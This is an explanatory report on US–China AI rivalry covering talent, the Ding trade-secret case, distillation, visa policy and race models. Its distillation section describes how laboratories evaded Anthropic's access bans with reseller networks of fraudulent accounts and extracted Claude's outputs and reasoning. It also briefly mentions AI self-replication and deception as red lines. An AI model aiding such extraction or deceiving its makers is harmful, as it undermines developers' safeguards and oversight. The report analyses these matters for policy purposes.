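All the NeurIPS counts include only people who publish, a weakness that matters a great deal for frontier models. Leading American researchers increasingly work in companies that keep their methods secret. Chinese researchers may have more reason to publish, since universities often reward papers at top conferences with promotion, and many Chinese companies release their models openly. The Economist raises both points about its own figures.

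Ma and Yang accept that their sample contains too many academics and too few people from industry. They believe this doesn't affect the direction of the change in the United States and China, according to Hindustan Times. But it could affect which country is ahead. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the exact shares as 40.6 per cent for China and 34.2 per cent for the United States, which would be a Chinese lead of about 1,600 people across all 25,677 authors. To close that gap, American companies would need to employ about 1,600 more unpublished researchers of the same standard than Chinese companies do. That is plausible, since OpenAI credited 483 people on GPT-5 alone, although some of them do publish and others aren't researchers.

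The same problem makes the ranking of workplaces hard to interpret. In 2025, Peking University and Tsinghua University took the top two places, and Google lost first place. This could mean that Chinese universities grew faster or that Google published less, and neither would show that Google's laboratories had become weaker.

The Economist calculates that, if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028. This forecast covers people who publish conference papers, and the number building frontier models could change quite differently, particularly if American laboratories publish even less.

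When Chinese researchers stop publishing, that is only weak evidence of a secret state laboratory, because many of them will have joined companies that keep their research private, including American ones.

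## Do foreign students and researchers carry AI know-how to rival states?

Some do, usually by taking their skills to a new job, which is legal unless they also take an employer's secrets. Know-how also crosses borders through published papers and the distillation of a rival's models, neither of which requires anyone to move, so a rule aimed at foreign students can affect only part of the flow.

### Papers and people

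In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Six of the eight were born outside the United States, according to *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025). America gained the idea partly by admitting immigrants, and Google's paper then made it available to everyone, including the engineers who later built DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. American researchers can learn from Chinese papers too, since DeepSeek has published the methods behind R1.

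A paper leaves out much of what an experienced researcher knows, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from breaking down. People take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Two of the clearest cases are Yang Zhilin, who returned from Pittsburgh and founded Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. Outsiders can't tell how much of either company's later progress came from what these men learned in America.

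Chinese laboratories also recruit many researchers in China, as DeepSeek's author lists show. Kraus argues that talent was DeepSeek's main advantage, because its computing resources were fairly modest. If so, keeping Chinese students out of American universities would have done little to stop DeepSeek.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

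Between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These were plans for systems that train models, but the list does not include a model's weights, which would have given a thief a trained model.

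By June 2022 Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a start-up in China, and in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, and that while he was in China an intern used his identification card to make it look as if he was in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

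In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department announced it as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his ruling he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

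The judge asked what Ding had known and intended during the months of the theft. The most striking evidence that he wanted to help China dates from after he had finished copying. In late 2023 he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to "the international level".

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer argued at the trial that he never did most of what he apparently planned. Zhisuan is now defunct, so the secrets may never have left Ding's accounts and computer.

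Other cases have involved narrower technology or an American recipient. In 2022 a former Apple engineer pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from the company's self-driving car project while preparing to join the Chinese carmaker XPeng. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok model while preparing to move to OpenAI.

An engineer named Gong received nearly four years in prison for stealing trade secrets in a case that did not concern AI. Unlike Ding, he had stressed the military value of his work. The Justice Department says he told Chinese talent programmes that the electronic components he hoped to develop would help determine the accuracy of radar.

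### Distillation

In 2026 American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American models, on a scale far beyond what one employee could take.

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
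| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory | Over 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks |
| September | Anthropic | Developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu | Nearly 200 million exchanges |
| 8 September | FBI, NSA and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu | Billions of tokens since late 2024 |

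The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the June figure from eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The September total, which may include some of the earlier exchanges, comes from a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. MeriTalk summarises the agencies' claim. OpenAI has made similar accusations, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of one effort to people associated with Moonshot.

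Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February it described how the laboratories got around this by using resellers, who run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time. A laboratory uses these accounts to send tens of thousands of variations on the same narrow request, such as a data-analysis task, and trains its own model on the answers. It can also have Claude write practice tasks, or grade another model's answers to guide training.

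DeepSeek's smaller campaign included requests for Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks it wanted these replies to teach its models to avoid censored subjects.

Distillation transfers a model's behaviour, such as how it writes code or uses tools, but does not give the copier the original weights or the engineering that Ding took. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, conceded in an April memo that copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

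### How good is the evidence of distillation?

Anthropic said it had identified the three laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and other technical traces. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

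The claims are specific, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also uses the accusations to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

The number of exchanges is a rough measure. The June figure averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which one busy programmer might reach, so Anthropic has to rely on patterns across many accounts. The resellers also deliberately mix distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so the totals could include some ordinary Chinese users who reached Claude through them.

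The same story, carried by The Business Times, gives the accusation some support. An unnamed person told Reuters that improved safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Such safeguards would be unlikely to delay Zhipu unless it had been using outputs from American models. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. Distillation and the new architecture could both have contributed.

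The American agencies went further in their September advisory, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reports. But the volume of copying alone doesn't establish how much it contributed to a model.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that American companies had distilled large numbers of Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* adds that the ministry objected to security agencies taking sides in a commercial matter.

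The ministry is right about the technique, which Anthropic also calls legitimate and widely used. The companies' complaint is about access. A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence allows others to use them, but Anthropic's terms forbid what it says the Chinese laboratories did, allegedly using false accounts.

Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would make distillation a route to AI without safety checks. This is plausible, because someone who collects answers about coding has little reason to collect refusals. But a developer can later train the distilled model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distillation, and in CAISI's tests Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests.

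### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to fight economic espionage. Prosecutors later used it to charge many academics with hiding Chinese posts or funding, without accusing them of stealing anything. MIT Technology Review counted 148 people charged by late 2021. Nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted, although many cases were still open.

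Several of the university cases collapsed:

- Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022.
- A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, after a first jury had failed to agree.
- A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024.

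None of these men worked mainly on AI. The initiative did catch some people who had lied. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese origin, of hiding his Chinese post and income.

The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 but said it would keep pursuing cases of Chinese economic espionage. According to The Wire China, the Justice Department then wanted to focus on cases like Ding's, which involved the alleged theft of critical technology from an important company.

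The prosecutions frightened far more people than were charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities in the winter of 2021–22 and published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2023. Seventy-two per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and most people who think about leaving a country do not leave.

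Actual departures also rose. Researchers at Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions found that 75 per cent more China-born scientists left the United States after the initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic occurred and jobs in China improved in the same years, so the initiative can't explain the whole increase. The effect looks small in AI, since most of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 stayed in the United States.

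Suspicion can also do damage outside universities. In November 2026 Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as chief executive of Nvidia over a scandal, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. The scandal involved Megaspeed, a cloud company under American investigation over suspected evasion of chip controls. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* describes weeks of coverage of espionage allegations involving a former Megaspeed executive, which Beijing called unsubstantiated. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang and said his return posed no risk to national security.

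### Nationality and signs of risk

Ding's conduct gave Google several reasons to scrutinise him, regardless of his nationality. He copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year, hid two outside roles and had someone else use his identification card. An immigration officer who interviewed him as a student in 2010 could not have seen any of this.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 350 of them from China, and one of the 350 is a thief. If the laboratory investigates everyone from China, it will investigate 349 innocent people. Suppose it instead investigates anyone who copies files in bulk or has an undeclared outside job, and 1 per cent of honest staff do one of these things by mistake. It will then investigate about ten innocent people, and it could also catch a thief from any other country. These numbers are invented, but a rule based on nationality will always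 do badly when thieves are rare, because nearly everyone it selects is honest.

Undeclared Chinese funding is a better sign that a researcher may be passing AI know-how to China, though the China Initiative showed how prosecutors can misuse such evidence. Universities had encouraged links with China, and some disclosure forms were vague. Failing to list an honorary post is weak evidence, while secretly running a competing company is much stronger, particularly if the person also has access to model weights.

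Laboratories can also limit what any employee can take. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had restricted how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because weights are large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which would give the company a better chance of noticing. This protection works regardless of the thief's nationality, even if nobody suspects them.

### Who may come, and who may leave

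The United States has added several hurdles for foreign researchers, while China has tried to attract young scientists and keep its own AI specialists at home.

| Date | Country | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | United States | A proclamation bars graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion policy |
| Early 2025 | China | Officials advise leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, according to The Wall Street Journal |
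| August 2025 | United States | The government proposes to limit student stays to four years unless it grants an extension |
| September 2025 | United States | A $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, takes effect for an initial 12 months |
| October 2025 | China | The K visa opens to young science and technology graduates, who do not need an employer's invitation |
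| February 2026 | United States | The H-1B lottery begins to favour applicants with high wages for their occupation |

The 2020 proclamation uses a person's institution as the sign of risk. This test is narrower than nationality, but it still covers students who never did military work. CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year.

The newer American measures apply to every nationality and don't target espionage. Kraus finds that AI talent was not a priority in them, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said nobody on his team would work on immigration. A four-year limit on students' stays is too short for most doctorates. The H-1B lottery ranks applicants' pay against others in the same occupation, so a well-paid event planner could have better odds than a young AI engineer who earns more.

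Policy towards Chinese students has also changed from month to month. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of some of them, including those in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said that America would welcome 600,000.

Chinese law allows the authorities to stop citizens who might harm national security or interests from leaving the country. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. Such controls stop people from taking secrets or skills abroad, which American officials also worry about when engineers return to China.

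The effect of the American rules on AI research is hard to measure. Kraus reports that in a survey of international students who planned to complete a doctorate and stay in the United States, 18 per cent said they would definitely not have come under a four-year limit, and another 31 per cent said they probably would not have. But the question was hypothetical, and these students had already come.

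Actual arrivals fell by less than that. The Institute of International Education found that new enrolments by international students fell by 17 per cent in autumn 2025. The total number of international students fell by only about 1 per cent, because most were already enrolled. These figures cover all subjects and nationalities, so they don't measure how many future AI researchers went elsewhere.

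### Does restriction protect more than it costs?

Supporters of restriction can point out that one insider could do enormous harm by stealing the weights of a frontier model. Vetting can miss someone who has no plan to steal when hired. The Chinese government can also pressure a researcher through relatives at home, and a 2017 law requires citizens to support state intelligence work. Employing fewer people from China in sensitive jobs would reduce the number of staff exposed to that pressure.

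That is a much stronger reason to restrict access to weights and the most valuable secrets than to keep out students, most of whom will never work near either. Keeping students out would also not stop distillation, because the accused laboratories could reach Claude through resellers.

Restriction also sends skilled people elsewhere. By 2025, ten of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group had gone to Chinese institutions, taking their American experience with them. If America had excluded all 100 at the start, it would have denied the ten that experience but lost the work of the 87 who stayed, many of whom would presumably have worked in China instead. One argument for restriction is that the ten included the founder of Moonshot, who may matter more than dozens of ordinary researchers, but no visa officer could have identified him in advance.

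Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets, but prefers better security and vetting to closed borders. He also argues that China is so close behind that its gains from copying are limited. This argument is less convincing for a laboratory's newest unreleased work, from which a thief would gain most.

Opponents of restriction also say that contact between researchers spreads ideas about safety, and there is some evidence that such ideas cross borders. In March 2024 scientists from China and Western countries, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI, among them systems that copy themselves or deceive their makers. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework also sets red lines, and the laboratory tested models for self-replication and deception. Zhipu made its safety commitments at the international summit in Seoul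 in May 2024 but did not keep the main one.

The meetings may not have caused the later work. Chinese researchers can read Western safety papers online, and they may have reached the same worries by watching their own models. The evidence also doesn't show that student visas matter much to the exchange, since the people at these meetings were mostly senior scientists who came for a few days. A doctoral student who spends five years in an American safety group may learn more than any visitor, but no study has examined whether such students' laboratories test models more carefully after they return home. If the exchange depends on short visits by senior scientists, China's advice against travel to America could harm it more than a limit on student visas would.

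## Would China keep going if American labs slowed down?

American companies have slowed down only briefly and voluntarily, so nobody has seen how China would respond to a long slowdown. Chinese officials and advisers reject slowing down, though they accept many safeguards. Chinese laboratories would probably keep going, but they would slow somewhat because part of their speed comes from following American work.

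### What Chinese officials and advisers say

Two days after Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open development of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether China would accept a slowdown. State media were blunter. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), and China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit".

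When Amodei called for a slowdown, he also called for keeping advanced chips from China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told reporters that Beijing would naturally wonder what cooperation on safety could look like on those terms. China could reject that combination and still accept a limit that bound both countries equally. But the Trump administration rejects a slowdown at home, so it can hardly offer Beijing such a limit.

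On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer described the official reply as a rejection of any coordinated slowdown. She says Beijing is concerned about AI risk but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. Premier Li Qiang's speech in Dalian in June 2026 fits her account. He warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, and wanted governments to regulate faster, but he did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly.

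MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects other Chinese statements about extreme risks. In one, Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, calls for the two countries to build trust and address "the existential risks of AI". MIRI argues for a halt to advanced AI and was looking for encouraging examples.

The clearest recent statements come from a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new essays urging caution. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post. But he also said governments should restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

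Gao's exception partly overlaps with Amodei's latest proposal, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors). However, an AI system could design a better successor without changing its own goals, and Gao's rule might allow that. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said that self-improvement had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Xue also warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, which would make Gao's rule hard to apply in time.

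Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that the pace of AI development should depend on evidence and market forces rather than on powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Gao and Gong are advisers, so they can't commit the government, but their position resembles the premier's.

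Chinese regulators have delayed models before. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan says companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules on generative AI and processed the first approvals. The regulators were mainly concerned with what chatbots might say about politics, and the delays affected releases rather than research. Still, the episode shows that the Chinese government will accept a commercial cost when it sees a threat to itself.

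AI-enabled hacking could become another such threat. A co-founder of Zhipu has predicted that China will have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027. Sheehan thinks China's existing regulatory system could handle such a model fairly smoothly.

### Talks between the two governments

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to cooperate on "AI guardrails", which Wang counts among the meeting's few concrete results. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

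The next day Bessent said that he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", according to the Arizona Daily Star's *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He said officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. He wanted the two sides to agree on which dangers matter most, such as uncontrollable agents or hackers who don't work for a state. He did not propose a slowdown, and said of the American laboratories, "They can slow down anytime they want to."

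In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as pending. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Bessent and He do not appear to have held their follow-up meeting on AI there, according to The Free Press Journal. By early December there was no public sign that the dialogue had held a meeting of its own.

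If the talks ever produced an agreement to slow down, Beijing could probably make Chinese companies obey. Wang notes that the authorities blocked Meta's purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus and barred Manus executives from leaving the country during the investigation. The case doesn't show whether Beijing would want to enforce a slowdown, or whether Americans could check that it had.

### How much speed comes from following?

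In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American work.

The estimate builds on a calculation by IFP, an American think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, that advantage should give America a lead of about 13 months. IFP calculates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, though it based this on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

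ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories gain slightly more than that, because distillation is only one way to benefit from being behind. A laboratory a few months behind can also copy methods that have already worked and buy training data after the price has fallen, and it may benefit from stolen secrets. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It also adds about two months to its estimate of America's lead to account for models that companies have not yet released.

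The ChinaTalk article considers two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the government or the companies limit the inputs to AI development, for instance by capping computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate research. The article predicts that America would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last.

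If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth roughly 3.25 months. American laboratories that halved their computing power would therefore lose about half of their present 6.5-month lead. Halving it again would eliminate the rest if Chinese laboratories still gained 6.5 months by following American ones. They would probably gain less, since there would be less new American work to copy.

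In the other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose the lead is 6.5 months and American companies add a six-month delay. The table shows how the gap would change, depending on how much progress Chinese laboratories lost without new models to follow.

| Progress lost by Chinese laboratories | Gap to unreleased American models | Gap to released American models |
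|---|---|---|
| Six months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Three months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| None | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

ChinaTalk's argument is close to the top row, where America loses nothing in the market by delaying and nearly doubles its real lead. People who fear a slowdown are imagining something like the bottom row, where customers could get a Chinese model almost as good as any released American one. But delaying a release doesn't slow research inside the company, so it does little about AI systems that help build their successors.

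### Objections to the estimate

The weakest part of the estimate is the share of Chinese laboratories' progress that it attributes to following American ones. *America First*, an essay that also predicts China would slow if America did, says its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use, and asks how anyone could separate their skill from what they borrowed. If Chinese laboratories are more efficient, a release delay would do little to slow them. ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments, so they should find at least as many improvements.

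American companies may also already be cutting off distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. At OpenAI, testers trying to recover a model's hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 per cent of the time and now succeed less than 1 per cent. If these defences last, China will fall further behind regardless of what America does, but it will also lose less from delayed releases. ChinaTalk doubts that they will last, particularly in coding, because anyone who uses a model to write software can see the code it writes and most of the actions it takes.

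Access to chips could affect China's progress more than an American slowdown would. The 16-fold figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts some of that access. VOA reports that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese alternatives, and the analyst Paul Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether these chips can sustain long training runs. Tighter controls would give America more room to slow down, but they would also strengthen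 Beijing's complaint that Washington wants to contain China.

China would keep developing AI, even if more slowly. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues that any danger posed by the best American models will appear in Chinese ones about six months later. If American laboratories stopped altogether, Chinese ones would catch up in roughly 6.5 to 13 months on ChinaTalk's figures, or sooner if they could still learn from existing American releases. An American slowdown could therefore allow extra time for safety work, but only a limited amount.

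A larger lead might not make American politicians any more willing to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that America is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Qian thinks China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data would matter little during a slowdown. On data, for example, Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

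### A model of the race

A belief about China can also change how safely Americans build AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, describe a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
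- Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for that team as a disaster.

If two teams have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is, each team's best response to the other is a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. Here that is 1/(0.5 × 2) = 1, so both teams are completely safe and there is no disaster.

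Now suppose one team believes its rival takes no care at all. If the rival wins, disaster is certain, so the team can avoid disaster only by winning without causing one itself. The chance of that is *s*(1 − *s*)²/2, which is highest when *s* is one third. This belief alone leads the team to cut its safety from 1 to one third. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| | Team keeps full safety | Team cuts safety to one third |
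|---|---|---|
| Rival takes no care | 100% | 93% |
| Rival takes full care | 0% | 63% |

If the team is right that its rival is careless, cutting safety lowers the risk slightly. If it is wrong, cutting safety creates a 63 per cent risk where there was none. A team that is unsure should keep full safety unless it thinks a careless rival is more than about 71 per cent likely. That threshold depends on the numbers chosen here. With enmity at 1, two teams would settle at half safety anyway, and a team's belief about its rival would make less difference.

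Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In this example the risk of disaster is zero when no team knows any team's capability, 56 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

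That supports Amodei's view that a large lead gives America room to be careful. The result concerns capability, so it does not mean that countries should hide their safety practices. In the example above, a team that learned its rival was careful would return to full safety.

Lower enmity also raises safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study what happens if the winner has promised to give away part of its profits. If half went to causes that every team valued as highly as its own profits, enmity would in effect halve, and the team with a lead of 0.2 would raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

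### What the model leaves out

The model treats each team's capability as independent of the others'. If Chinese laboratories gain speed by following American ones, an American slowdown also slows them, so American laboratories would lose less ground by being cautious than the model implies. The model also assumes that precautions always slow development, but a careless developer may have to stop when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did in September. And it leaves out harm from the losing teams' systems, although an AI system that is months behind can still help someone attack a company network.

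The teams choose only once, so they can't respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. As they advance, the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop, provided the other does too.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the news arrives too slowly, both may race until disaster. The same happens when each firm thinks its rival is probably one that never stops. With moderate trust, the firms could stop immediately or race to disaster, and with high trust endless racing becomes rare. Better monitoring doesn't always help, since a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop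 first.

Other theorists are less hopeful. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, because they fear coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the usual case for racing assumes that some other actor is racing or soon will be.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may also apply to the United States and China. Bessent and Ma Jihua have each accused the other side of being unwilling to slow down. The model predicts that if each government believes this about the other strongly enough, both will keep racing, even when each would stop if the other did.

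## How can a claim about an unseen programme be judged?

Beliefs about a rival's secret work are hard to check. Governments have judged secret weapons programmes before, and in four famous cases we can compare what officials feared with what they later learned.

| Fear | What officials believed | What they later learned | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Germany might build a bomb first | Germany never built an industrial programme | Little information, and respect for German physicists |
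| Missile gap, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union would have 140–200 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1961 | It had four | Analysts expected the Soviets to deploy the missile they were testing |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | A country with nuclear weapons would do without them | The programme had 40–50 facilities | Western officials assumed that Soviet leaders reasoned as they did, and the sites looked ordinary |
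| Iraq's weapons, 2002–03 | Iraq had active nuclear, biological and chemical programmes | It had no active programmes and no substantial stockpiles | Analysts stopped testing a reasonable suspicion |

### The German bomb and the missile gap

According to the Nuclear Museum, Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. Research continued, but on a much smaller scale than the Manhattan Project. The Allies didn't know this and went on fearing a German bomb, knowing that Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel Prize winner, was working for the Nazis. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, ordered an intelligence mission called Alsos to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to have one soon. Heisenberg's talent was good evidence that Germany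 could work on the physics, but very weak evidence that it was building the factories a bomb would need.

The missile gap began with real Soviet achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, the agency's analysts accepted as fact Premier Nikita Khrushchev's 1959 statement that mass production had begun. An intelligence estimate approved in February 1960 projected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

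The analysts had seen the Soviets keep testing their first missile, the SS-6, and reasonably expected them to deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge, and crews could not keep it fuelled for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model.

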